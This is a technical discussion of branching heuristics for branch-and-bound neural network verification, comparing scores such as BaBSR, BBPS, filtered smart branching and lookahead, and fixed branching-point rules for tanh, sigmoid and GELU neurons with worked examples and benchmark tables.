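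Results against other scores are more mixed. The table gives the mean number of branches for Bunel and colleagues' quick estimate of improvement, the directional gap, and a slower method that computes trial bounds for a shortlist of splits, in that order.

| Network | Quick estimate | Directional gap | Trial bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 1,699 | 8 | 6 |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | 33,533 | 52,884 | 19,768 |
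| CIFAR-10 Base | 63,474 | 48,757 | 34,936 |
| MNIST ConvBig | 911 | 996 | 651 |

A few very hard problems dominate these means. On the Deep network the quick estimate has a median of one branch, and on the Wide network the directional gap has the lower median, 4 against 5, despite its higher mean. Trial bounds needed the fewest branches on all four networks, but on the Deep network their extra computation made them slower overall than the directional gap.

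The ablations also tested the score's two factors separately. Replacing A, the coefficient from the relaxed bound, with the real network's gradient at the corner raised the mean on the Deep network from 8 to 310,939. Measuring the gap at the centre of the input box instead of the corner raised the mean only to 11 on the Deep network, and from 52,884 to 79,847 on the Wide network. Using the corner helps, but A matters far more. Attribution scores like Lin and Hong's may have the same weakness, because they also start from gradients of the real network. The risk is lower for tanh than for ReLU, whose gradient is exactly zero for every inactive neuron. The tanh gradient is never zero, but it is already down to 0.01 at z = 3.

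Li and colleagues leave sigmoid and attention to future work. The corner and the coefficients would carry over unchanged, since bound propagation produces them for any activation, but the rule about which side to ignore would have to change. For tanh on 0 to 3, the lower line is the chord between the endpoints, and tuning can't improve it because no other valid lower line is higher anywhere on the interval. The upper line can be any tangent, and tuning its slope can remove much of the error there. ReLU is the reverse, with a fixed upper line and a tunable lower one, and so is tanh on intervals where it bends upward. On an interval such as −3 to 3, both lines have some freedom to move. A version for smooth activations would therefore have to decide for each interval which side to count.

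The size of the gain is harder to carry over. Suppose z* = 1.5 for that same neuron. If its coefficient is positive, the lower line is 0.408 below the curve there, and a split at 1.5 closes this gap because the new chords meet the curve at that point. But the split may move the worst input to a different corner. If the new worst input puts the neuron at 0.75, the new lower line is 0.18 below the curve, and a good part of the apparent gain is lost. If the coefficient is negative, the upper line already touches the curve at 1.5, so the score is zero. VeriNet's matrix would contain an own error of 0.634 whichever sign the coefficient has.

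A later branching score in Xue's thesis starts from the same kind of point, the solution of the parent's relaxed problem, but uses it to estimate how much each half would improve on the parent's bound. To do this, it extends the solution to every layer of the network. Xue also proves that for some splits the parent's solution gives the minimum for one half, so the verifier can skip computing that half's bound.

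## Scoring neurons by an estimate of the bound after the split

VeriNet's impact score measures the error a neuron adds to the bound before any split. A more direct approach is to try splitting each candidate neuron in turn, bound both halves, and keep the split that gives the best bound. This method has long been used in integer programming, where it is called full strong branching. It finds the best split for one step of the search, but takes too much computation for large networks.

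### The cost of trying every split

Bunel and colleagues tested a digit classifier with 4,804 ReLU neurons, and bounding one subproblem with a linear program took more than two seconds. If all the neurons were unstable, strong branching would need to solve 9,608 linear programs to choose the first split. That would take more than five hours, but the time limit for the whole proof was one hour.

Bound propagation is much faster than linear programming, but it speeds up ordinary splits too. Strong branching needs 2,000 bound computations to score 1,000 neurons. A verifier with a faster score could use those computations to make 1,000 splits, almost enough for a complete tree ten levels deep. To be worthwhile, strong branching would have to choose a neuron good enough to save more than 2,000 bound computations.

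When there are few candidates, a version that needs less computation works well. For networks with a handful of inputs, Bunel and colleagues halve the range of each input in turn and bound both halves with a fast method by Wong and Kolter, which takes one backward pass per bound. They then split the input whose worse half has the highest bound. On five-input networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, this method solved 98.4 percent of 188 properties within an hour. An otherwise identical version that always halved the input with the widest range did clearly worse.

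Doing the same for ReLU neurons would take two backward passes per neuron, so Bunel and colleagues needed a score that covers all the neurons in one pass.

### BaBSR: comparing only the constants

Their ReLU score is usually called BaBSR, after the verifier that introduced it. Suppose the backward pass has reached a ReLU neuron whose output has coefficient A in the bound on h. Write the value entering the neuron as z = w·y + b, where y contains the outputs of the previous layer and b is the neuron's bias, the constant added to its weighted sum. Also write

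r = u/(u − l) and t = −u·l/(u − l).

The upper line of an unstable ReLU neuron is r·z + t. Wong and Kolter's method uses the parallel line r·z as the lower one. The neuron therefore contributes the following to the bound:

- without a split: A·r·(w·y + b) − max(−A, 0)·t
- in the inactive half, where z ≤ 0: nothing
- in the active half, where z ≥ 0: A·(w·y + b)

Each contribution has a constant part and a part that depends on y. Working out the effect of the y part would mean continuing the backward pass to the input, separately for each neuron. BaBSR drops it and compares the constants, which gives an estimated gain for each half:

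- inactive half: −A·r·b + max(−A, 0)·t
- active half: A·(1 − r)·b + max(−A, 0)·t

The score is the absolute value of the smaller gain. All the coefficients A come from the same backward pass, so one pass is enough to score every neuron.

For example, take a neuron with an interval from −1 to 3, A = −2 and b = 0.4. Then r and t are both 0.75, and the constant without a split is −0.6 − 1.5 = −2.1. It rises to 0 in the inactive half and to −0.8 in the active half. The gains are 2.1 and 1.3, and the score is the smaller gain, 1.3. The score leaves out the change in the coefficient on w·y, which goes from −1.5 to 0 in the inactive half and to −2 in the active half. In the active half its magnitude grows by a third, which can cancel part of the estimated gain.

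Bunel and colleagues justify the shortcut by observing that the constants usually account for most of the improvement when the weights in each layer have similar magnitudes. However, the score is zero whenever A is positive and b is zero, no matter how much the split would help. When all the scores are close to zero, Bunel and colleagues recommend another rule, such as a random choice that favours layers without many zero weights.

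### Why the shortcut fails on smooth functions

Shi and colleagues extended BaBSR to other functions as a baseline for their own score. For each half of the split, they take the new bounding lines, keep the resulting constant, and drop the coefficients on the previous layer, as Bunel and colleagues do.

Dropping w·y from a line a·z + e leaves the constant a·b + e. This is the line's height at z = b, the neuron's input when every output of the previous layer is zero. With no bias, the constant is the line's intercept, e.

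For an unstable ReLU neuron, the interval always contains z = 0, where the upper line is furthest from the function. A smooth neuron's interval may not contain zero, and after a split at least one half usually doesn't contain it in its interior. In that half, the constant is the height of the line at a point the neuron never reaches. In a sigmoid network, the previous layer's outputs are always above zero, so even the case the constant describes cannot occur beyond the first layer.

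### BBPS: a shortcut to the input

GenBaB, the branch-and-bound method of Shi and colleagues, instead keeps the coefficients and shortens the rest of the backward pass. Its score is called BBPS, for "bound propagation with shortcuts". The verifier did most of the computation for this score earlier, when it propagated bounds from each neuron back to the input to find that neuron's pre-activation interval. GenBaB saves the linear functions computed along the way.

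The estimate for one half of a split takes five steps.

1. Look up the saved bounds. For each neuron i in the layer, and for every x in the input region, L_i·x + λ_i ≤ z_i ≤ U_i·x + μ_i.
2. Pick the neuron j to test and a branching point p. Compute new lines for the half, from l to p or from p to u.
3. Start from the bound the parent subproblem had at this layer's outputs, h(x) ≥ Σ A_i·σ(z_i) + c. Replace σ(z_j) with its new line and every other σ(z_i) with its old one. This gives h(x) ≥ Σ B_i·z_i + c′, where only B_j and c′ differ from their values without the split.
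4. Substitute the saved lower function for z_i where B_i is positive and the saved upper function where B_i is negative. The result is a linear function of the input, h(x) ≥ G·x + g.
5. Take its smallest value over the input box, G·x₀ − ε‖G‖₁ + g.

Step 4 is the shortcut because it goes directly from the neuron's layer to the input, whereas ordinary bound propagation would go back through every layer in between.

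BBPS takes far less computation than strong branching. A CIFAR-10 network with six layers of 200 neurons has about 0.8 million weights, so a full backward pass takes about 0.8 million multiplications, and strong branching over 1,000 neurons takes about 1.6 billion. For each half of a split, BBPS only has to change one neuron's share of G, a vector of 3,072 numbers, which comes to about 6 million multiplications for all 1,000 neurons. The saved functions take up about 6 million numbers, or 25 megabytes. Shi and colleagues note that most of the running time still goes into bounding the subproblems after the split.

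None of the five steps depends on the activation function. If one value feeds several functions, step 3 adds up all their contributions. In an LSTM, for example, the same value enters both a tanh and a multiplication.

### A worked example

For example, a tanh neuron might have the interval −1 to 3 and coefficient +1. Its input is a network input x, so the saved bounds are exact. Because the coefficient is positive, bound propagation uses the lower lines. The branching point is 1, the middle of the interval. Without a split, the line through the curve's endpoints rises slightly above the curve near −1, so the minimum-area lower line touches the curve at −0.97 instead.

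| | No split | Left half, −1 to 1 | Right half, 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower line | 0.439z − 0.323 | 0.816z − 0.055 | 0.117z + 0.645 |
| Intercept alone | −0.323 | −0.055 | 0.645 |
| BBPS: lowest value of the line over the input box | −0.762 | −0.871 | 0.528 |
| True minimum of tanh | −0.762 | −0.762 | 0.762 |

The intercept rises by 0.268 in the left half and by 0.968 in the right, so the extended BaBSR predicts a gain of at least 0.268. The actual gain is at most 0.0003, because the bound without a split is already within 0.0003 of the true minimum, which is at z = −1, and the left half still contains that point.

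BBPS estimates a bound for the left half that is 0.109 below the parent's, so it gives no reason to split this neuron. The estimate is lower because the minimum-area lower line on [−1, 1] lies further below the activation function at z = −1 than the parent's line does. The verifier can keep the parent's bound for that half, so the real change is zero.

Now add a second neuron:

h = 1.6 + tanh(z₁) − tanh(z₂),

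where z₁ runs from −1 to 3, as before, and z₂ runs independently from 0 to 1. The true minimum is 0.077, but the minimum-area lines give a bound of −0.017, so the proof fails. Splitting z₂ at 0.5 gives bounds of 0.358 and 0.054, which completes the proof. Splitting z₁ at 1 leaves the left half open.

The extended BaBSR wrongly ranks z₁ first, because it wrongly estimates a gain of 0.268 for z₁ and a change of −0.119 in the worse half for z₂. BBPS ranks z₂ first, but only narrowly, with estimated changes in the worse halves of −0.095 for z₂ and −0.109 for z₁.

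### Combining the two halves

BBPS produces two estimates per neuron, one for each half of the split, and the ranking depends on how the verifier combines them. In the example, ranking by the better half would put z₁ well ahead of z₂, with an estimated gain of 1.29 against 0.07.

The conference version, Shi (2025), gives a formula for each half but no rule for combining them. *Formal Verification for Neural Networks with General Nonlinearities via Branch-and-Bound*, an earlier version by Shi, Jin and colleagues, states the aim of splitting the neuron whose worst branch has the highest bound. That version cut intervals into three pieces rather than two, so it took the minimum of three estimates.

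Scoring a split by its worst branch ignores what happens in the others, though it is a natural choice because the verifier has to prove every branch. Suppose the bound is −1.9 and there are two kinds of split, each with the same effect at every depth. The first raises one half by 0.3 and proves the other half immediately. The second raises both halves by 0.5. Scoring by the worse half favors the second kind, which needs four levels and 15 splits. The first kind needs only seven splits, because one subproblem stays open at a time.

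Bunel and colleagues mention the product of the two bounds as an alternative used in integer programming. How the bounds are combined may matter more for smooth networks than for ReLU networks, because one half of a tanh neuron can be nearly flat while the other is still curved.

### What BBPS leaves out

The margin in the example is narrow because step 5 takes the worst case over the whole input box. In the left half of z₂, the new upper line, 0.940z + 0.010, only has to hold up to z = 0.5. But z₂ can still be 1 in the input box, and there the line reaches 0.950, above the parent's 0.855. BBPS therefore estimates a loss of 0.095.

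The actual bound improves much more, because the verifier adds the constraint z₂ ≤ 0.5 through a multiplier, as in Beta-CROWN. The line then matters only up to z₂ = 0.5, where its height is 0.480, and the bound on this half improves by 0.375.

The error can change the ranking. If the coefficient of tanh(z₂) were −1.2 instead of −1, splitting z₂ would help more than splitting z₁, with gains of 0.451 and 0.085 for the two halves. But BBPS would estimate a loss of 0.114 for the worse half and choose z₁. A verifier could fix this by including one multiplier per candidate. Clip-and-Verify's sorting method would find the multiplier's best value, though sorting 3,072 coefficients for each half of each candidate would make the score slower.

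The score also ignores the tuning of the lines. In the earlier version, the target is the best bound over all permitted slopes and multipliers, but the score uses one set of lines for each half. In the left half of z₁, the tangent at −1 is also a valid lower line, and it gives −0.762 instead of −0.871. Tuning would find this tangent and remove the estimated loss of 0.109. For z₂, the tangent at 1 is exact at the worst point, so tuning would prove the whole property without a split. A score based on untuned lines can therefore lead the verifier to split neurons whose error tuning would have removed anyway.

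The shortcut itself also loosens the bound. Suppose the bound at some layer is h ≥ v₁ − v₂, where v₁ = tanh(s) + x, v₂ = tanh(s), and s runs from −1 to 1. Ordinary propagation subtracts first, so the tanh terms cancel and leave x. The shortcut bounds v₁ from below and v₂ from above separately, and so loses 0.109, the distance between the lower and upper lines that bound tanh(s).

This loss doesn't occur in the first hidden layer, where z is exactly linear in the input. It tends to grow with depth, so if the verifier compares raw estimates from different layers, neurons near the input may look better than they are. Subtracting an estimate for the unsplit neuron, computed with the same shortcut, would remove much of that bias.

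The saved functions come from the initial verification, so the shortcut still uses the original lines after 20 splits in earlier layers. The real backward pass uses the tighter lines those splits produced. BBPS also counts only the direct gain, which suits GenBaB because GenBaB keeps the other neurons' intervals fixed.

Even with these gaps, BBPS beat the extended BaBSR on most of the smooth networks that Shi and colleagues tested.

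### Filtered smart branching: real bounds for a shortlist

A verifier can also use a rough score to narrow the field and then do strong branching on what remains. In *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition*, De Palma, Bunel and colleagues do this for ReLU networks with filtered smart branching, or FSB:

1. Compute two cheap scores for every unstable neuron in one backward pass. One is a variant of BaBSR and the other is the backup score, described below.
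2. In each layer, shortlist the neuron that is highest on each score.
3. For each neuron on the shortlist, compute real bounds for both halves by fast bound propagation. The program runs two propagation methods and keeps the tighter bound.
4. Split the neuron whose worse half has the highest bound.

With five hidden layers of 200 neurons, the shortlist has at most ten neurons, so step 3 bounds at most 20 subproblems instead of 2,000. Each layer gets its own places on the list, so the quick scores are never used to compare neurons from different layers, where they are probably least reliable. FSB takes more computation per split than BaBSR, but the extra is relatively small because De Palma and colleagues' final bounds take many passes anyway. They found that FSB produced much smaller search trees than BaBSR and was competitive with a graph neural network trained to imitate strong branching,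 without the long training.

They describe the variant of BaBSR in step 1 as a change from a maximum to a minimum, meant to favour splits that help both halves. The printed formulas do the opposite. For the ReLU neuron above, with estimated gains of 2.1 and 1.3, the original formula gives 1.3 and the modified one gives 2.1. The confusion comes from the sign of the bias term, which makes the larger term inside the absolute value correspond to the smaller gain. The error affects only which neurons reach the shortlist, because step 4 compares real bounds and does favour splits that help both halves.

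De Palma and colleagues remark that FSB would also work for other activation functions. They consider a split worthwhile if the convex hulls of the pieces together cover less than the convex hull of the whole curve, which is the smallest convex region that contains the curve over the interval. They add that FSB's two quickly computed scores would need to be adapted to the new function's lines and that a suitable bounding method would have to be chosen. For tanh and sigmoid, they point to CROWN's lines.

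Any curved function meets that condition, but meeting it does not guarantee a better bound, because the two lines of a relaxation usually enclose more than the hull. In the worked example, the hull of the left half lies inside the hull of the whole interval, yet the new lower line is 0.109 below the old one at z = −1. FSB's scores would reflect this, since it computes the real bounds. The remark also does not specify where to split. For a smooth function, the verifier would have to choose that point before it could bound the two halves.

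Shi and colleagues compared FSB with BBPS on models that contain ReLU alongside other functions, splitting only ReLU neurons. On four vision transformers, the verifier solved the same number of cases with either score (47, 70, 63 and 55). In the other benchmark, a network outputs an operating plan for a set of power plants, and the verifier checks the plan against physical constraints that involve sine, sigmoid and products. Of the 22 cases without a counterexample, it verified 18 with FSB and 21 with BBPS. With splits on all functions, GenBaB verified all 22.

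FSB's worse result is surprising because FSB checks real bounds. The shortlist may be one reason, since BaBSR helps to choose it and BaBSR's constants may be poor guides in a model with so many other functions. But a difference of three cases on one benchmark is weak evidence either way.

### The backup score and why it works only for ReLU

BaBSR gives some neurons scores very close to zero. De Palma and colleagues replaced Bunel and colleagues' random fallback with a second score, which later verifiers adopted as the backup score:

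max(−A, 0) · (−u·l/(u − l)).

This score is the coefficient times t, the intercept of the neuron's upper line. It does not estimate the new bound. For an unstable ReLU neuron, t is also the largest vertical distance between the upper line and the function, which occurs at z = 0. Splitting there makes the neuron's relaxation exact, so the split removes this error completely.

Shi and colleagues tested the combinations on ConvSmall, a convolutional ReLU network, with 1,000 CIFAR-10 images.

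| Branching score | Verified |
|---|---|
| Backup score only | 45.0% |
| BaBSR without the backup score | 45.6% |
| BBPS without the backup score | 46.0% |
| BaBSR with the backup score | 46.2% |
| BBPS with the backup score | 46.2% |

They conclude that the backup score seems to dominate the results and hides BBPS's advantage. That is doubtful, because the backup score alone did worst (first row). It seems more likely that the backup score helps where BaBSR's score isn't useful, and that both combinations then reach about the same limit. All the differences are small. Without the backup, the two scores differ by four images out of 1,000, and the best and worst rows in the table differ by 12.

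For smooth functions, the intercept is no longer a measure of error. Compare three intervals for a tanh neuron with coefficient −1:

| Interval | Intercept of the upper line | Largest distance between the lines |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0.055 | 0.109 |
| 1 to 3 | 0.823 | 0.132 |
| 3 to 6 | 0.998 | 0.004 |

The backup score would put the third neuron first, although tanh is nearly flat over its interval and a split would gain very little. The upper line crosses z = 0 far outside the interval, at a height close to 1, because tanh is close to 1 on the interval. Shi and colleagues leave a backup score for general functions to future work. A natural candidate is the coefficient times the largest distance between the upper and lower lines, which is close to what VeriNet's error matrix already stores.

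### Looking two splits ahead

FSB checks the bounds immediately after a split. A split can also be valuable because it makes the next one more effective, and *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) extends the search to account for this effect.

Their method takes a shortlist of neurons and simulates a split on each. In each half, it uses a score that is quick to compute to pick a second neuron to split as well. It then scores the resulting subproblems, combines the scores into one number for the original candidate, and restores the verifier to its state before the simulation. FSB is the special case with a depth of one, where BaBSR produces the shortlist and the simulation runs at every step of the search.

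At depth two, each candidate takes six bound computations, two for the first split and four for the second, so choosing among 15 candidates takes 90. Davis and colleagues therefore use lookahead only near the top of the tree, where a bad split doubles the most work, and then return to a score that takes less computation.

They combine the scores a and b of the two halves with

a·b/(a + b + 1),

which rewards balance. In the verifier Marabou, a and b count the ReLU neurons that become stable in each half. A split that stabilizes nine neurons in one half and one in the other scores 0.8, while a split that stabilizes five in each scores 2.3. In alpha-beta-CROWN, a and b measure improvements in the bounds, and the method adds half of the combined value to the score of the first split.

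In alpha-beta-CROWN, on six image networks, lookahead solved 413 of the problems that needed branch and bound and FSB solved 411. The average speedup on each network was between 15 and 24 percent. Running lookahead for one, five or ten rounds made little difference.

The results varied more in Marabou. The table shows how many problems it solved within 30 minutes with BaBSR and with its own score, pseudo-impact, each with and without lookahead.

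| Benchmark | Problems | BaBSR | With lookahead | Pseudo-impact | With lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation-pattern properties | 235 | 30 | 47 | 19 | 24 |
| Networks used in computer systems | 120 | 80 | 80 | 82 | 94 |
| MNIST, 20 layers of 20 | 500 | 183 | 192 | 130 | 141 |
| MNIST, 2 layers of 256 | 500 | 370 | 369 | 405 | 407 |
| MNIST, 4 layers of 256 | 500 | 281 | 286 | 298 | 295 |
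| MNIST, 6 layers of 256 | 500 | 248 | 254 | 240 | 240 |

The largest improvement, from 30 to 47 problems solved, depends on the depth parameter. When Davis and colleagues set it to 1, 4, 5, 6, 8 and 10 in that experiment, the method solved 36, 36, 47, 36, 36 and 45 problems. All of these beat BaBSR, but the main experiment used 5, the best value, and the pattern suggests some luck. The method also adds a fixed amount of computing time, so it is faster overall only on hard problems. One easy problem went from 0.22 seconds to 2.48, and one hard problem went from 538 seconds to 66.

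When lookahead simulates a split, it also gives the verifier an interval for each later neuron in both halves. Every input falls in one of the halves, so the smaller lower limit and the larger upper limit hold for the unsplit problem too. If a ReLU neuron is stable within these limits, the verifier can treat it as exact without splitting it. In Marabou this saved an average of 33 seconds on the computer-systems benchmark and had no effect on the activation-pattern properties. Davis and colleagues left it out of alpha-beta-CROWN because tighter intervals can lead to looser bounds in that verifier.

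They describe and test only ReLU splits, but some parts of the method would carry over to smooth networks. Combining the intervals of the two halves works for any function and any branching point. In the earlier example, a split at z₁ = 1.5 left a later neuron with an input between 0 and 3.25 in one half and between 2.72 and 3.03 in the other. The verifier could use these intervals to lower that neuron's upper limit from 3.53 to 3.25 without actually splitting.

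Other parts of the algorithm would need changes. Neurons with smooth activations never become stable, so counting stable neurons is useless and only the bound-based score would work. The algorithm also removes each neuron from the candidates once it has simulated a split on it. This does no harm for ReLU, because splitting the same neuron again has no effect. For a tanh neuron with a large error, however, the second split may be the best available, and a two-step search that excludes it would miss the case where looking ahead matters most.

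## Fixed branching points: midpoint, output midpoint, zero and inflection point

BBPS needs a branching point before it can score a neuron, because the score uses the new lines for both halves. Choosing the point takes the least computation with a fixed rule that uses only l, u and the activation function. Four such rules appear in the literature: the input midpoint, the output midpoint, zero and the inflection point. None of them depends on the rest of the network, so a natural first test is the relaxation gap, which also describes one neuron on its own.

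### How each rule places the cut

The input midpoint is p = (l + u)/2. Shi and colleagues call it the straightforward choice, and the baseline in their ablation study always uses it. The full GenBaB falls back on it when its table of stored points has no valid entry. Global optimisation software offers the same rule under the name bisection, for example in AIMMS's solver documentation page *Point selection strategy*. The midpoint does best on a curve that bends equally everywhere, because the gap there grows with the cube of the width. Pieces of widths a and b then leave a total gap proportional to a³ + b³, which for a fixed a + b is smallest when a = b.

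The output midpoint is the point p where

σ(p) = (σ(l) + σ(u))/2.

Henriksen and Lomuscio split sigmoid and tanh neurons at the output midpoint in VeriNet, but give no argument for this choice. If s is the average of the function's values at the two ends of the input interval, the branching point is p = ln(s/(1 − s)) for sigmoid and p = ½·ln((1 + s)/(1 − s)) for tanh. For tanh on the interval from 0 to 3, s = 0.498 and p = 0.55.

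Splitting at the output midpoint is the best choice for narrowing the neuron's output range, because each half covers exactly half of the range and any other cut leaves one half with more. It differs clearly from splitting at the input midpoint when one end of the interval lies far into the flat part of the curve. For tanh on the interval from 0 to 10, the input midpoint is 5, where tanh is already 0.9999, so the left half still covers nearly the whole output range. The output midpoint is at input 0.55, where tanh is 0.5. But the lines of a relaxation can slope, so a smaller output range does not reduce the gap by an equal proportion. In this example, the total gap falls from 5.00 to 2.43 with the input midpoint and to 2.37 with the output midpoint.

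Splitting at zero comes from ReLU, where it makes the neuron's relaxation exact. Lin and Hong also split tanh neurons at zero in their main experiments. For tanh, this works best on a wide symmetric interval such as −3 to 3, where the midpoint and output midpoint are also zero. On that interval, splitting at zero lowers the gap from 3.87 to 2.45, while splitting at 0.5 would lower it to 2.57.

An inflection point is a point where the second derivative changes sign. Splitting there leaves a curve on each side that bends only one way, so one bounding line is the chord and the other is a tangent. The verifier therefore avoids the step-by-step search for a tangent through one end of the curve that VeriNet's procedure sometimes needs. The gap formula for such curves also applies directly to both halves, and later splitting either half in the middle typically removes about three quarters of its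 remaining gap.

Henriksen and Lomuscio's definition of an S-shaped function requires the inflection point to be at zero. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, require only that the function is bounded, smooth and never decreasing, with exactly one inflection point, which can be anywhere. (They define an inflection point as a point where the first derivative changes sign, but they must mean the second derivative, because a sigmoid's first derivative never changes sign.) Under their definition, a sigmoid shifted to the right by 2 is still S-shaped, but its inflection point is at 2 instead of zero.

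### Zero means opposite things for tanh and GELU

For sigmoid and tanh, zero is the inflection point, where the curve is almost straight. For GELU, zero is where the curve bends most.

Write Φ(z) for the normal probability in GELU's definition and φ(z) for the normal density. GELU is then zΦ(z), with slope Φ(z) + zφ(z) and second derivative

φ(z)·(2 − z²).

The third derivative is −zφ(z)·(4 − z²), so the second derivative has its extremes at 0 and ±2. Omae, Sakai and colleagues (2026) compute these values for several activations in *Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss* to bound the curvature of a network's training loss. The same values are useful for choosing where to split a neuron.

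| | Sigmoid | Tanh | GELU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second derivative at zero | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Largest size of the second derivative | 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Where it is largest | ±1.32 | ±0.66 | 0 |
| Inflection points | 0 | 0 | ±√2 |

GELU's second derivative falls to half its peak by about ±0.8, passes through zero at ±√2 and reaches only −0.11 at ±2. So nearly all of the bending is one upward turn around zero, like a rounded version of ReLU's corner, with a slight downward bend on either side.

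The sigmoid is a rescaled and shifted tanh, sigmoid(z) = ½ + ½·tanh(z/2), so its smaller figure does not make it an easier function. Stretching the input by two and halving the height leaves areas unchanged, so the sigmoid's gap on −2 to 6 equals the gap of tanh on −1 to 3. Results for tanh carry over to the sigmoid if every branching point is doubled.

Inflection points are also useful outside branching. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026) uses them to find the range of GELU's slope over an interval [l, u], as part of a method that bounds the difference between two networks. The slope only rises or only falls between consecutive inflection points, so its largest and smallest values must occur at l, u, −√2 or √2, and at most four evaluations give the exact range.

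*Accelerating Private Large Transformers Inference through Fine-grained Collaborative Computation* (2024) replaces GELU with a separate simpler function on each of several pieces, and puts boundaries at the inflection points, ±√2, because the curve changes relatively smoothly there. For a verifier that fits straight lines, this is a reason to split elsewhere, because a line already follows the curve well where it hardly bends, and a split helps most where the curve bends sharply.

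### Worked example: tanh on −1 to 3

Without a split, the minimum-area upper line is the tangent at the midpoint, z = 1, where its height is 0.762. The lower line touches the curve at z = −0.97 and meets it again at the right endpoint, so its height at z = 1 is 0.117. Multiplying the difference, 0.645, by the interval's width, 4, gives a gap of 2.58.

| Rule | Branching point | Gap, left | Gap, right | Total |
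|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input midpoint | 1 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| Output midpoint | 0.117 | 0.10 | 1.04 | 1.14 |
| Zero, also the inflection point | 0 | 0.08 | 1.22 | 1.30 |

On the input interval [−1, 3], the slope of tanh is 0.42 at −1, 1 at 0, 0.42 at 1 and 0.01 at 3. Most of the bending is therefore between 0 and 3, and a split at zero leaves all of that part in one piece of width 3. The output midpoint has the same problem. Because the curve is steepest near zero, the output reaches the middle of its range at an input of only 0.117.

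The input midpoint divides the large downward bend between the two pieces. The left piece, −1 to 1, still contains the inflection point, but both bends are shallow there, so its gap is only 0.22 even though it is two units wide. Keeping every piece free of inflection points is therefore a poor goal in itself. The midpoint is also nearly the best cut here, as moving it to the best point, near 1.05, lowers the total by less than half a percent.

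The earlier version of GenBaB cut intervals into K equal parts, mainly with K = 3 for networks without ReLU. Cutting this interval into equal thirds, at 0.33 and 1.67, leaves a total of 0.34. That is only slightly better than the 0.39 from two pieces, and the verifier has to bound three subproblems instead of two. Cutting at 1 and then cutting only the right half again, at 2, also produces three pieces, but their total is 0.27. With two-way splits, the verifier can decide after the first cut where another is worth making.

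The gap counts the error of both lines, but a bound uses only one of them. If the coefficient is −1, the lower bound on −tanh(z) uses the upper line and is −1.60 without a split, while the true minimum is −0.995. Splitting at the input midpoint gives a bound of −1.03 on the worse half, compared with −1.15 at the output midpoint and −1.18 at zero. The three rules rank in the same order as they do by gap, but their bounds are much closer together than their gaps of 0.39, 1.14 and 1.30. If the coefficient is +1, as in the earlier BBPS example, no branching point makes a useful difference.

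### Worked example: GELU on −1 to 4

Here the upper line is the chord through the endpoints, and its height at the middle, z = 1.5, is 1.921. The lower line passes through the right endpoint and touches the curve at about z = 0.89. Its height at the middle is 1.366, so the gap is 5 · 0.554 = 2.77.

| Rule | Branching point | Gap, left | Gap, right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0.07 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
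| Inflection point | 1.414 | 1.09 | 0.12 | 1.21 |
| Input midpoint | 1.5 | 1.18 | 0.10 | 1.28 |
| Output midpoint | 1.97 | 1.63 | 0.04 | 1.67 |

Zero was the worst choice for tanh and is clearly the best for GELU. It cuts through the corner, leaving a left piece that is close to 0 and a right piece that is close to z. The other three rules all cut to the right of the corner, where GELU is almost straight. The whole upward turn stays in the left piece, and the right piece had very little error to remove. The inflection point is hardly better than the input midpoint, which it happens to be close to. The output midpoint does worst because GELU's output rises almost in proportion to z once z is above 1, so the middle of the output range is far from the corner. (VeriNet does not support GELU, so this is a test of the rule and not of the verifier.)

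Zero is not quite optimal here because the right side of the interval is much longer than the left. A cut near 0.2 would leave a gap of about 0.42. Cutting at zero works best on a symmetric interval. From −3 to 3, it lowers the gap from 8.98 to 0.71, while a cut at √2 leaves 3.66.

There is also a practical reason to cut GELU at zero. In their appendix, Shi and colleagues bound GELU differently depending on whether the interval crosses zero. If it does not, the interval contains at most one inflection point, and they can choose the lines much as they would for a sigmoid. If it does, they use the chord as the upper line and choose the lower line from a range of tangents.

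The chord is always valid in the second case. Its slope is

(u·Φ(u) + |l|·Φ(l)) / (u + |l|),

which is a weighted average of Φ(l) and Φ(u). GELU's slope is Φ(z) + zφ(z), so it is below Φ(l) at the left end, where z is negative, and above Φ(u) at the right end. The curve therefore drops below the chord as it leaves the left end and climbs back to it from below at the right end. In between it has no chance to cross, because on such an interval it can bend downward only near the ends. After a cut at zero, each half falls under the simpler of the two cases.

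The bound confirms the ranking more strongly than it did for tanh. With a coefficient of +1, the bound uses the lower line, whose minimum without a split is −1.27, at z = −1, although GELU never goes below −0.17. Splitting at zero raises the bound on the worse half to −0.22, while splitting at the input midpoint raises it only to −0.72. With a coefficient of −1, the bound uses the upper line, which is already exact at z = 4, where −GELU has its minimum, so again no split helps.

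### Intervals that do not contain the point

Zero and the inflection points are fixed, and many pre-activation intervals do not contain them. For sigmoid and tanh, the two midpoint rules always give a point inside the interval.

Unlike a ReLU neuron, a smooth neuron may still need a split when its interval excludes zero, as Shi and colleagues point out in the earlier version of GenBaB. Zero can't serve as the branching point in that case, so the verifier must use another rule or leave the neuron unsplit, as Lin and Hong's verifier does.

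GELU has the opposite problem with the inflection rule. An interval such as −3 to 3 contains both inflection points, so the rule does not determine where to cut. A verifier could cut at both, but the middle of the three pieces, from −√2 to √2, would contain the whole corner.

The output midpoint can also fail on GELU, because GELU falls from nearly 0 for very negative inputs to −0.17 at about −0.75 before it rises. On the interval from −3 to 0, the outputs at the two ends are −0.004 and 0, and the only point whose output is their average, −0.002, is about −0.004. Splitting there gives a right piece 0.004 wide and a left piece that is almost the whole original interval. If l and u have equal outputs, no point strictly between them has the average output. A verifier that uses this rule on GELU therefore needs a fallback.

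### Cuts very close to an endpoint

A rule can also give a valid point that barely helps. For example, tanh on [−0.05, 3] has a gap of 1.31. Splitting at zero leaves almost no gap on the left piece, which is only 0.05 wide, and 1.22 on the right. This doubles the number of subproblems but removes only 6 percent of the gap. Splitting at the input midpoint, 1.475, leaves a gap of 0.33, a 75 percent reduction.

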